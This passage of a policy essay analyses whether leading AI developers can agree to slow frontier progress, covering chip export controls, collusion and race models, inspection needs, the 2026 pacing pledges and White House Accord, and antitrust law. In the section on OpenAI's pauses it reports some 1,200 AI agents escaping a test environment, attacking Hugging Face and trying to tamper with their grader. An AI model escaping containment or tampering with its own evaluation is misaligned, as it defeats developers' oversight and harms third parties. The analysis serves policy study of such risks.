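| November 2026 to January 2027 | Tighter: rule on rented chips (November) | $130 billion (forecast) | 12% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The table is weak evidence against the objection. Revenue grew most slowly after the controls tightened and faster after they loosened, but the April 2025 restriction reduced Nvidia's revenue directly by removing its H20 sales to China, whatever American developers were doing. The last figure is a forecast that excludes data-centre sales to China and covers a quarter with an extra week.

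The frontier also seemed to speed up after the December loosening. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 156.2 in February 2026, or about one point a month. It then rose to 162.5 by June, or about 1.6 points a month. The H200 decision can hardly have caused this by increasing the supply of chips, because Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales to China in May, as Beijing had refused to approve the purchases. The dates of policy announcements are therefore a poor guide to when chips shipped.

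Training also takes too long for such a comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5 within weeks of the July 2025 reversal, when it had already bought or rented the chips and done most of the work. A change in chip supply might affect a release many months later, by which time the policy may have changed again. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". But American models released that month can't show how American companies will respond.

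Fast AI progress can also lead to tighter controls. McGuire expects chip sales to China to become harder to defend as AI becomes more obviously important. If so, tighter controls and faster progress would occur together even if the controls had no effect on speed. Companies' revenue, new training methods and domestic competition also changed throughout these two years. Four policy changes are far too few to separate the effects of the controls from those of these other factors.

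The rental rule could provide a better test after its February 2027 deadline. If foreign data centres lose their Chinese customers and American developers rent the same chips, researchers should be able to work out from contracts and cloud spending how much compute moved. They could then check whether the developers that rented those chips released models sooner than those that didn't.

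## When a few rivals can keep an agreement to slow down

If the US government sets no limit on speed, the American developers would have to agree on one themselves. Premise 5 is that they can, because there are few of them. No regulator would enforce a voluntary agreement, so it would last only if each developer expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists have spent decades studying price-fixing firms, which have the same problem because no court will enforce a cartel.

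### The textbook price agreement

The standard case appears in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on when mergers make price-fixing easier. In it, N equal firms sell the same product. Together they earn a profit of π in each period at a high price, and nothing at a price equal to cost. Each firm values a euro of profit in the next period at δ euros today, where δ (the discount factor) is between 0 and 1.

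1. A firm that keeps to the high price earns π/N in every period. This stream is worth (π/N)/(1 − δ) today.
2. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes all the customers and earns π once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, so it earns nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping the agreement pays if (π/N)/(1 − δ) is at least π, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/N.

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement | The same limit as an interest rate per period |
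|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |

With more firms, each has more customers to steal and a smaller share of the joint profit to lose.

These thresholds are easy to meet if interest is the only reason to discount the future. If the interest rate is 10% a year and rivals take a year to react, as many as 11 firms could keep the agreement, so it hardly matters whether there are three developers or five.

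The number of firms matters more when they doubt they will survive to earn future profits. If there is a 30% chance each year that an outsider's invention wipes them all out, and the interest rate is 10%, a euro next year is worth 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64, today. That is enough to sustain an agreement between two firms but not three. The threat of entry also makes agreements harder to sustain. If there is a 50% chance in each period that a newcomer enters and forces the price down to cost, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67, the same as three firms that are safe from entry. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to enter, so the controls could help American developers keep an agreement.

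In theory, it makes no difference how far firms' patience exceeds the threshold. Bruttel tested this in a pricing experiment with pairs of players, who colluded less often when the threshold was higher. A higher threshold may therefore make an agreement harder to keep even among patient firms, although the experiment didn't vary the number of firms.

### How a slowdown differs from a cartel

An AI developer that secretly trains a better model during a pause still has that model when the others find out, and they have to resume from behind. A firm that cheats on a cartel, by contrast, is no better placed than its rivals after a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar argument about innovative markets, where they conclude that collusion is harder because a firm with a large technical advantage has little to fear from its rivals' retaliation.

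An AI race might endanger the lives of those who join it, whereas undercutting a cartel doesn't. This shared danger gives every developer some reason to hold back, whatever the others do. It also makes the threat of punishment less believable, because a developer that restarts the race to punish a cheat exposes itself to the same disaster.

In Gan's race model, a voluntary pledge to slow down fails because each firm would gain by speeding up again. But firms in the model can't react to each other, and an agreement has a better chance when they can.

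### A race against safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can react to each other at every moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, is either constant or rises with the firm's distance above the threshold.

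A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that development costs nothing and that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Suppose that both firms start level and exactly at the threshold. They can race at speed 1, or they can pace themselves at speed g and stay safe. Joint racing makes profits grow at the rate α − β, and joint pacing makes them grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ above the threshold, the two choices are worth:

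- pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
- racing: 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), meaning that the hazard is at least as large as the profit growth the firms give up.

As an invented example, suppose α is 60% a year, β is 40% a year and g is one half. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace, so pacing pays if the hazard is at least 10% a year. Firms that believe the hazard is 2% a year will race, even if there are only two of them.

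This comparison only shows which of two joint choices is better for both firms. It doesn't yet show that either firm will stick to pacing, since each might do better still by racing while the other paces. In this model, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. If one speeds up, the other does too, so the cheat gets no lead and earns only what a joint race would have given it. For that reason, the same 10% turns out to be the point at which pacing becomes an equilibrium. Pacing can hold above 10%, but the firms may still race:

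| Hazard in the example | Can permanent racing be an equilibrium? | Can permanent pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| 10% to 30% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 30% a year | No | Yes |

The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, here 30% a year. If a leader at the threshold has a rival that always races, it can slow to speed g for a while. The leader then gives up 30% a year of its own profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Once the hazard is above 30%, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both firms can't be an equilibrium.

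Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Two firms could understand the danger equally well and both prefer to slow down, yet still race because neither expects the other to do so. A public agreement could help, even without penalties, by changing those expectations.

Faster safety research moves both boundaries down. If g rises from one half to three quarters, they fall to 5% and 15%, because firms give up less growth by pacing. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. The formulas also imply that fiercer rivalry widens the middle range. Raising β from 40% to 50% leaves the second boundary at 30% but lowers the first to 5%, because a joint race then earns the firms less.

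If the firms start above the threshold, they have to wait for safety research to catch up, and their existing models stay dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 20% and a discount rate of 25%, the firms in the example would wait up to about two years. If safety research needed longer than that, they would keep racing. This is a reason to make an agreement early.

Firms in this model care only about their own profits. If their managers also cared about the other people a disaster would harm, pacing would be easier to sustain than these figures suggest.

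### A leader that waits to be caught

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower always races. Its progress adds no danger while it is behind, because danger depends only on the frontier's distance from the threshold. Slowing down would also make waiting less attractive to the leader. The leader can slow to the speed of safety research, or pause completely if it is above the threshold, until the follower catches up. Both then keep to the safe pace. Sometimes the leader does better by racing a little longer before it waits, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader never waits.

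By waiting, the leader gives up its advantage to gain a partner, so it needs to know how the follower will behave once they are level. In one numerical example in the paper, the leader waits if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, but races at once if it expects the follower to keep racing, because waiting is then worth about 1.5% less to it than racing.

In this equilibrium, a company in fourth place would want to keep going until it caught up, and the companies in front would have to let it, which a pledge freezing every developer where it stands would not allow.

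The paper suggests in a footnote that its results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If the leader were American and the follower Chinese, the American developer would slow down, and the Chinese developer would race until it was level before slowing down too. If the Chinese developer started six months behind, and the leader moved at half speed while doing safety research, it would catch up in a year. American policy is meant to prevent a Chinese developer from catching up.

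Chip controls could change the result by lowering the follower's top speed, which the model sets equal to the leader's. If a shortage of chips held the Chinese developer to three quarters of full speed, catching up would take two years instead of one. Below half speed it would never catch up, and the American leader could keep to the safe pace indefinitely without an agreement with China, though the American companies would still need one with each other. The argument for the controls is strong if safety research is fast and the follower depends little on copying the leader. If safety research is slower, the leader has to slow down too, and a follower short of chips can keep up more easily.

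### Models that rivals can't see

Because developers keep their unreleased models secret, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a version in which a model becomes public only after a fixed delay. A firm can race for the length of the delay before its rival notices. The rival can't close the resulting lead, because both firms race at the same speed after that.

Pacing can still be an equilibrium if the lag is short enough. With the same invented numbers as before, and a discount rate of 25%, the longest lag that allows it depends heavily on the hazard:

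| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 4 months |
| 12% a year | 8 months |
| 15% a year | 20 months |
| 20% a year | 44 months |
| Above 30% a year | Any length |

Secrecy does the most harm to an agreement when the danger is only just large enough to make slowing down worthwhile. A developer that cheats then keeps its lead and loses little from the race that follows. When the danger is high, the prospect of that race deters cheating even if discovery takes years. Developers who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore also disagree about how much inspection they need.

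The hidden-model version probably understates the problem, because in that version a model creates danger only after its release. In reality, a developer could lose control of a model that it uses only internally, or use the model to speed up development of its next one.

Distrust is a separate obstacle. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but can't resume. Each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when both would have stopped if they had trusted each other. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make an agreement to stop at once fail, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection restores the agreement, because the second firm then stops almost immediately after the first.

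### What inspectors would need to see

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause by the United States and China, illustrates what inspectors would have to check. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view.

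Verifying a slowdown takes several checks, because each misses something the others can catch. Counting chips shows how much compute a developer has, but the developer can move chips from serving customers to training without buying any. Inspectors therefore also need records of what the chips are doing, including small experiments as well as large training runs. Even complete records would not show whether a better method had produced a stronger model from the same amount of compute, so somebody also has to test the developer's best internal model regularly. The outside evaluators that some developers offered to admit in 2026 might be able to do this.

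Mistaken accusations are dangerous too. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a cartel in which a firm that loses its sales can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers have stopped buying. It has to start a price war anyway, or cheats would go unpunished, but it can limit the damage by ending the war after a while. AI developers that raced for six months because of a false alarm could stop again, but they would still have the more dangerous models they had built. Good inspection catches cheats and also protects honest developers from such mistakes.

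Deterring a country from cheating takes less inspection than reliably catching it. In Gan's example of two countries, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, and an open race follows, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so cheating is no better than keeping the agreement once p reaches 32%. But at that level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, more than four times as much as either country would find worthwhile in the example.

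The amount needed also grows during a pause. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret programme can overtake the paused leader sooner, so inspectors have less time to find it. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the dates. For Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause, a limit on new chips may matter as much as inspections.

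### Whether fewer developers would help

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* can't show that fewer developers would find it easier to pace themselves, because its model always has two. Adding firms to the model would require a new assumption about profits. If each extra rival reduced a firm's profit growth by another β, a race among all the firms would become less rewarding, and pacing would be worthwhile at a lower hazard. Having more firms might then make pacing easier, as long as they could all observe each other.

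In *Racing to Ruin*, the number of firms also matters less when firms can instantly see each other stop. With two such firms, development never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival had already stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it and have the same reason to follow.

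The repeated pricing game gives the clearest support for the idea that fewer firms can keep an agreement more easily, but its result assumes that the firms are equal. Ivaldi and colleagues also report that two equal firms with limited production capacity need a discount factor of 0.50 to sustain an agreement. If one firm has three quarters of the capacity, they need 0.75, because the smaller firm can do little to punish the larger one. An agreement between one dominant AI developer and one weak one could therefore be harder to sustain than an agreement among three equals. Ivaldi and colleagues also think that larger groups find it harder to agree on terms, though they say there is little research on this.

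A small group is also easier to trust because it is less likely to include a developer that would never slow down. Suppose that each developer independently has a 10% chance of being unwilling ever to slow down. The chance that all of them are willing is then 59% for five developers and 73% for three. If the two Chinese developers that were within six months of the frontier in September 2026 really dropped out, the chance would rise by 14 percentage points. If they stayed six months behind and kept racing, the three American developers would still have to worry about them, even though fewer developers would need to agree.

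## The 2026 attempts to agree on pace, and antitrust law

The second half of 2026 was the first serious test of premise 5. Several chief executives of the few leading American developers publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. By early December they had accepted audits and board oversight but had announced no joint limit on speed, partly because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

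### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that the letter asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The letter supports the race models because its signers could see the pressure from inside the companies. It also suggests they didn't expect their employers to solve the problem without help.

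That month, OpenAI lost control of a model during a test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and slowed its other development. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only training aimed at deployment. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

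So a company can stop briefly without an agreement. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident and needed to fix its security whatever its rivals did. A company that has had no accident has less reason to stop.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

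1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express lists four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

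Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, since no rival had to agree. Coordinating on speed is harder. Holland & Knight give a checkpoint as an example. Once a model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before developing the model further or releasing it. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

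Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". He didn't think the government had to join the companies' talks, but he said it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

### How the other companies replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. None of the three named a limit on speed or said when one would begin.

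Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* noted that these talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow down.

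Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* ("The AI giants want to slow down"), he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harm to customers, but it is weaker for the kind of harm studied in race models, a catastrophe that mostly hurts people who never bought the model.

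The three closest rivals were therefore already talking, as premise 5 predicts for a small group. But a single reluctant company, such as Meta, could matter. By November Meta's best model was ahead of every Chinese one, so Meta might well have taken the lead if the others had paused for six months.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", so the companies could expect little help with a waiver.

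### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

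The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

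The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing. The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's race model, audits without such a limit don't slow the companies.

On 3 December, the White House and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Of the six American developers that were within a year of the frontier in September, all but Thinking Machines had signed. Getting them to accept these mild terms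 took little more than two weeks after Amodei's essay.

### What had changed by December

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later ones for 14 days, except in safety work.

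Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", and Epoch AI's scores support that description. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's scale in six weeks, which is twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September. If the delay pushes back the release by as much, Anthropic may have risked losing first place.

Anthropic's rivals hadn't visibly done the same. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases preceded Anthropic's announcement, so Google wasn't exploiting the delay, but they came after Hassabis had endorsed pacing. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 in late November. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

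The commitment to embedded evaluators progressed further than any commitment on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but finds that evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

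Three months is a short time to negotiate a limit on speed, so this record doesn't prove that the companies can't agree on one. Besides their rivalry, they faced two large obstacles in a hostile government and the antitrust laws.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they judge reasonableness in two main ways.

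Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects. Price-fixing, rigging bids and dividing up markets belong here, and so do agreements between competitors simply to produce less. Other agreements get the "rule of reason", under which a court works through three questions:

1. Can the plaintiff show that the agreement substantially harms competition?
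2. If so, can the defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible?
3. If they can, could they have got the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement?

A plaintiff would argue that a joint slowdown limits output, because AI customers pay for steady improvement as well as for today's models. If a court accepted this argument and found no wider joint project behind the agreement, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save the agreement.

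In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that even under the rule of reason, competitors can't argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would therefore have to show that a slowdown helps competition, and couldn't defend it by arguing that it saves lives.

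Some experts think the companies could legally agree to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also invokes the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which protects a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. Suppose three companies run a joint programme to find out why agents escape from test environments, and agree not to train larger swarms until the programme reports its findings. Because the restriction is part of a research project, it has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge than a mere promise to go slower. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, whom Clubic quotes, similarly thinks the companies created their own legal difficulty by the way they presented their plans. They could have stressed common safety protocols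 and let slower releases follow from them.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which Congress later extended, gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research. A shared safety research laboratory could therefore qualify, but a limit on each company's own training runs probably wouldn't.

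### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September.

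Their evidence is almost entirely public, with no leaked emails or minutes. Stan reports that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

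The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But they deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. According to the news site Arab48, the injunction would forbid joint limits on development speed, computing, training and release dates.

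The case looks weak on the facts known so far. Four executives can approve of an essay without promising each other anything, and Google's releases make it harder to argue that the company had agreed to slow down. Damages would also be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show how much better Claude or Gemini would otherwise have become. The suit would be much stronger against companies that had signed a real limit and kept to it.

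The reported rulings have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let the company separate itself.

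### Which kinds of coordination are risky

| Form of coordination | Legal risk | Main legal question | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments that each company makes and publishes alone | Low | Did it make them conditional on what rivals do? | Small, unless rivals follow |
| Shared safety research and warnings about threats | Low | Do the companies also share prices, product plans or release dates? | Indirect, by helping safety work catch up |
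| Common evaluators and standards | Moderate | Can rivals use them to delay a competitor or learn its plans? | Small, but they make promises easier to check |
| A joint limit on speed, compute or release dates | High | Is it simply an agreement to produce less? | Large, if the companies keep to it |

Sharing research and warnings is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI, but warns that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Even when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cooperated defensively, against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head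 of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that it was something "we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

*The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, argues that common standards are riskier because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival can release its model. A standard can also become an upper limit. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could reduce this risk by agreeing only on minimum safeguards and leaving each company free to do more. They have had little official guidance, because the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

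A joint limit on speed will last only if the companies can monitor each other and respond to cheating. Courts look for such arrangements when they decide whether a cartel exists, so the steps that make a slowdown more reliable also make the companies easier to sue.

### What an exemption would have to contain

The waiver that Amodei described in September would let companies discuss a limit, but they would need separate protection to carry one out.

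A friendly regulator couldn't provide that protection alone either. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say that it doesn't intend to sue, but subscribers could still sue. Informal approval gives even less protection. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if they discussed release dates at their regular meetings.

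Congress would have to pass a statute. To support a real limit on speed, it would have to:

- name the permitted conduct, such as limits on training compute or a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor;
- exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages;
- block private lawsuits and claims under state law as well as federal prosecution;
- require a public official to approve the limit and supervise it;
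- let new companies join on equal terms, and expire unless Congress renews it.

The Defense Production Act already contains something similar. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and oversees, though the president would have to want such an agreement.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about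 shared research, but that doesn't settle whether the law allows a joint limit on pace.

A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has had more success. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it wouldn't let them agree on pace. By mid-September, lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill.

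Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that separately obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. Amodei had moved in this direction by November. His second essay calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and wider pacing of frontier development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the speed limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to improve later ones. Amodei would also let a government agency block the training of models that are too capable for their safeguards, which goes well beyond the control over releases he proposed in June.

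### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

Many critics think the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using the exemption as a pretext for a cartel. The French developer Mistral said that some incumbents were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies can afford heavy regulation and the rules could hurt open-source rivals. Half a century ago, the economist George Stigler argued more generally that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

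Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, but whether they do depends on the threshold. Hot Air repeats a claim that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. At $2 an hour for a rented H100, a training run of that size would cost about $14 million, which a start-up could raise. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. If the claim is accurate, critics have a reasonable complaint about the draft, and Congress could fix it by raising the threshold.

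A limit on the pace of development doesn't necessarily protect the leader. If it applies only above a certain level of capability, followers can catch up to that level while the leader waits. A rule that froze every company in its present position would protect incumbents much more. So would fixed costs for audits and lawyers, which burden small companies most. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its delay. Some investors may have expected regulation to help Anthropic, but one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is poor evidence of that.

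The critics also object to leaving so much power with the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. The evaluators are a weak point. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, and a firm with a contract that large has a reason to keep its client happy. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government. His proposed law would allow either government evaluators or licensed private ones. Public funding, or letting the regulator choose each company's evaluator, would address this conflict of interest better than a licence would.

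### China's complaint about the club

China Daily, a state newspaper, described the proposed agreement as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Global Times saw the agreement as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

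The complaint about the order is fair. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would probably settle their standards before anyone asked China to accept them, and the United States would keep its chip controls in the meantime. Supporters can answer that Chinese developers don't have to sign an agreement for a short slowdown, since they were almost six months behind in September. They can add that three companies already in contact can settle terms faster than a larger group from two hostile countries. These arguments don't hold for a slowdown of a year or more, because Chinese developers could catch up before it ended.

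Amodei includes China in his plan for global coordination, and he welcomed the hotline that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September. The hotline lets them warn each other about AI incidents, but it doesn't commit either government to slowing down.

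## How much time a lead buys

A slowdown that excludes China can last only as long as the American lead. Premise 6 is that the lead gives American developers time to slow down and still stay ahead. That depends on the size of the lead, how fast Chinese developers keep advancing, and whether anyone would use the time for safety work.

### The proposal to spend part of the lead

In February 2025, Amodei explained to ChinaTalk how he could fear an AI race and still support chip controls. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing on. He thought opponents of AI legislation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. But if America had a two-year lead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its models safe and still be ahead.

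A country can get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He said the plan might be futile. The two years were an illustration, not his estimate of the real gap. The *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" had already argued that each month of lead would matter for safety.

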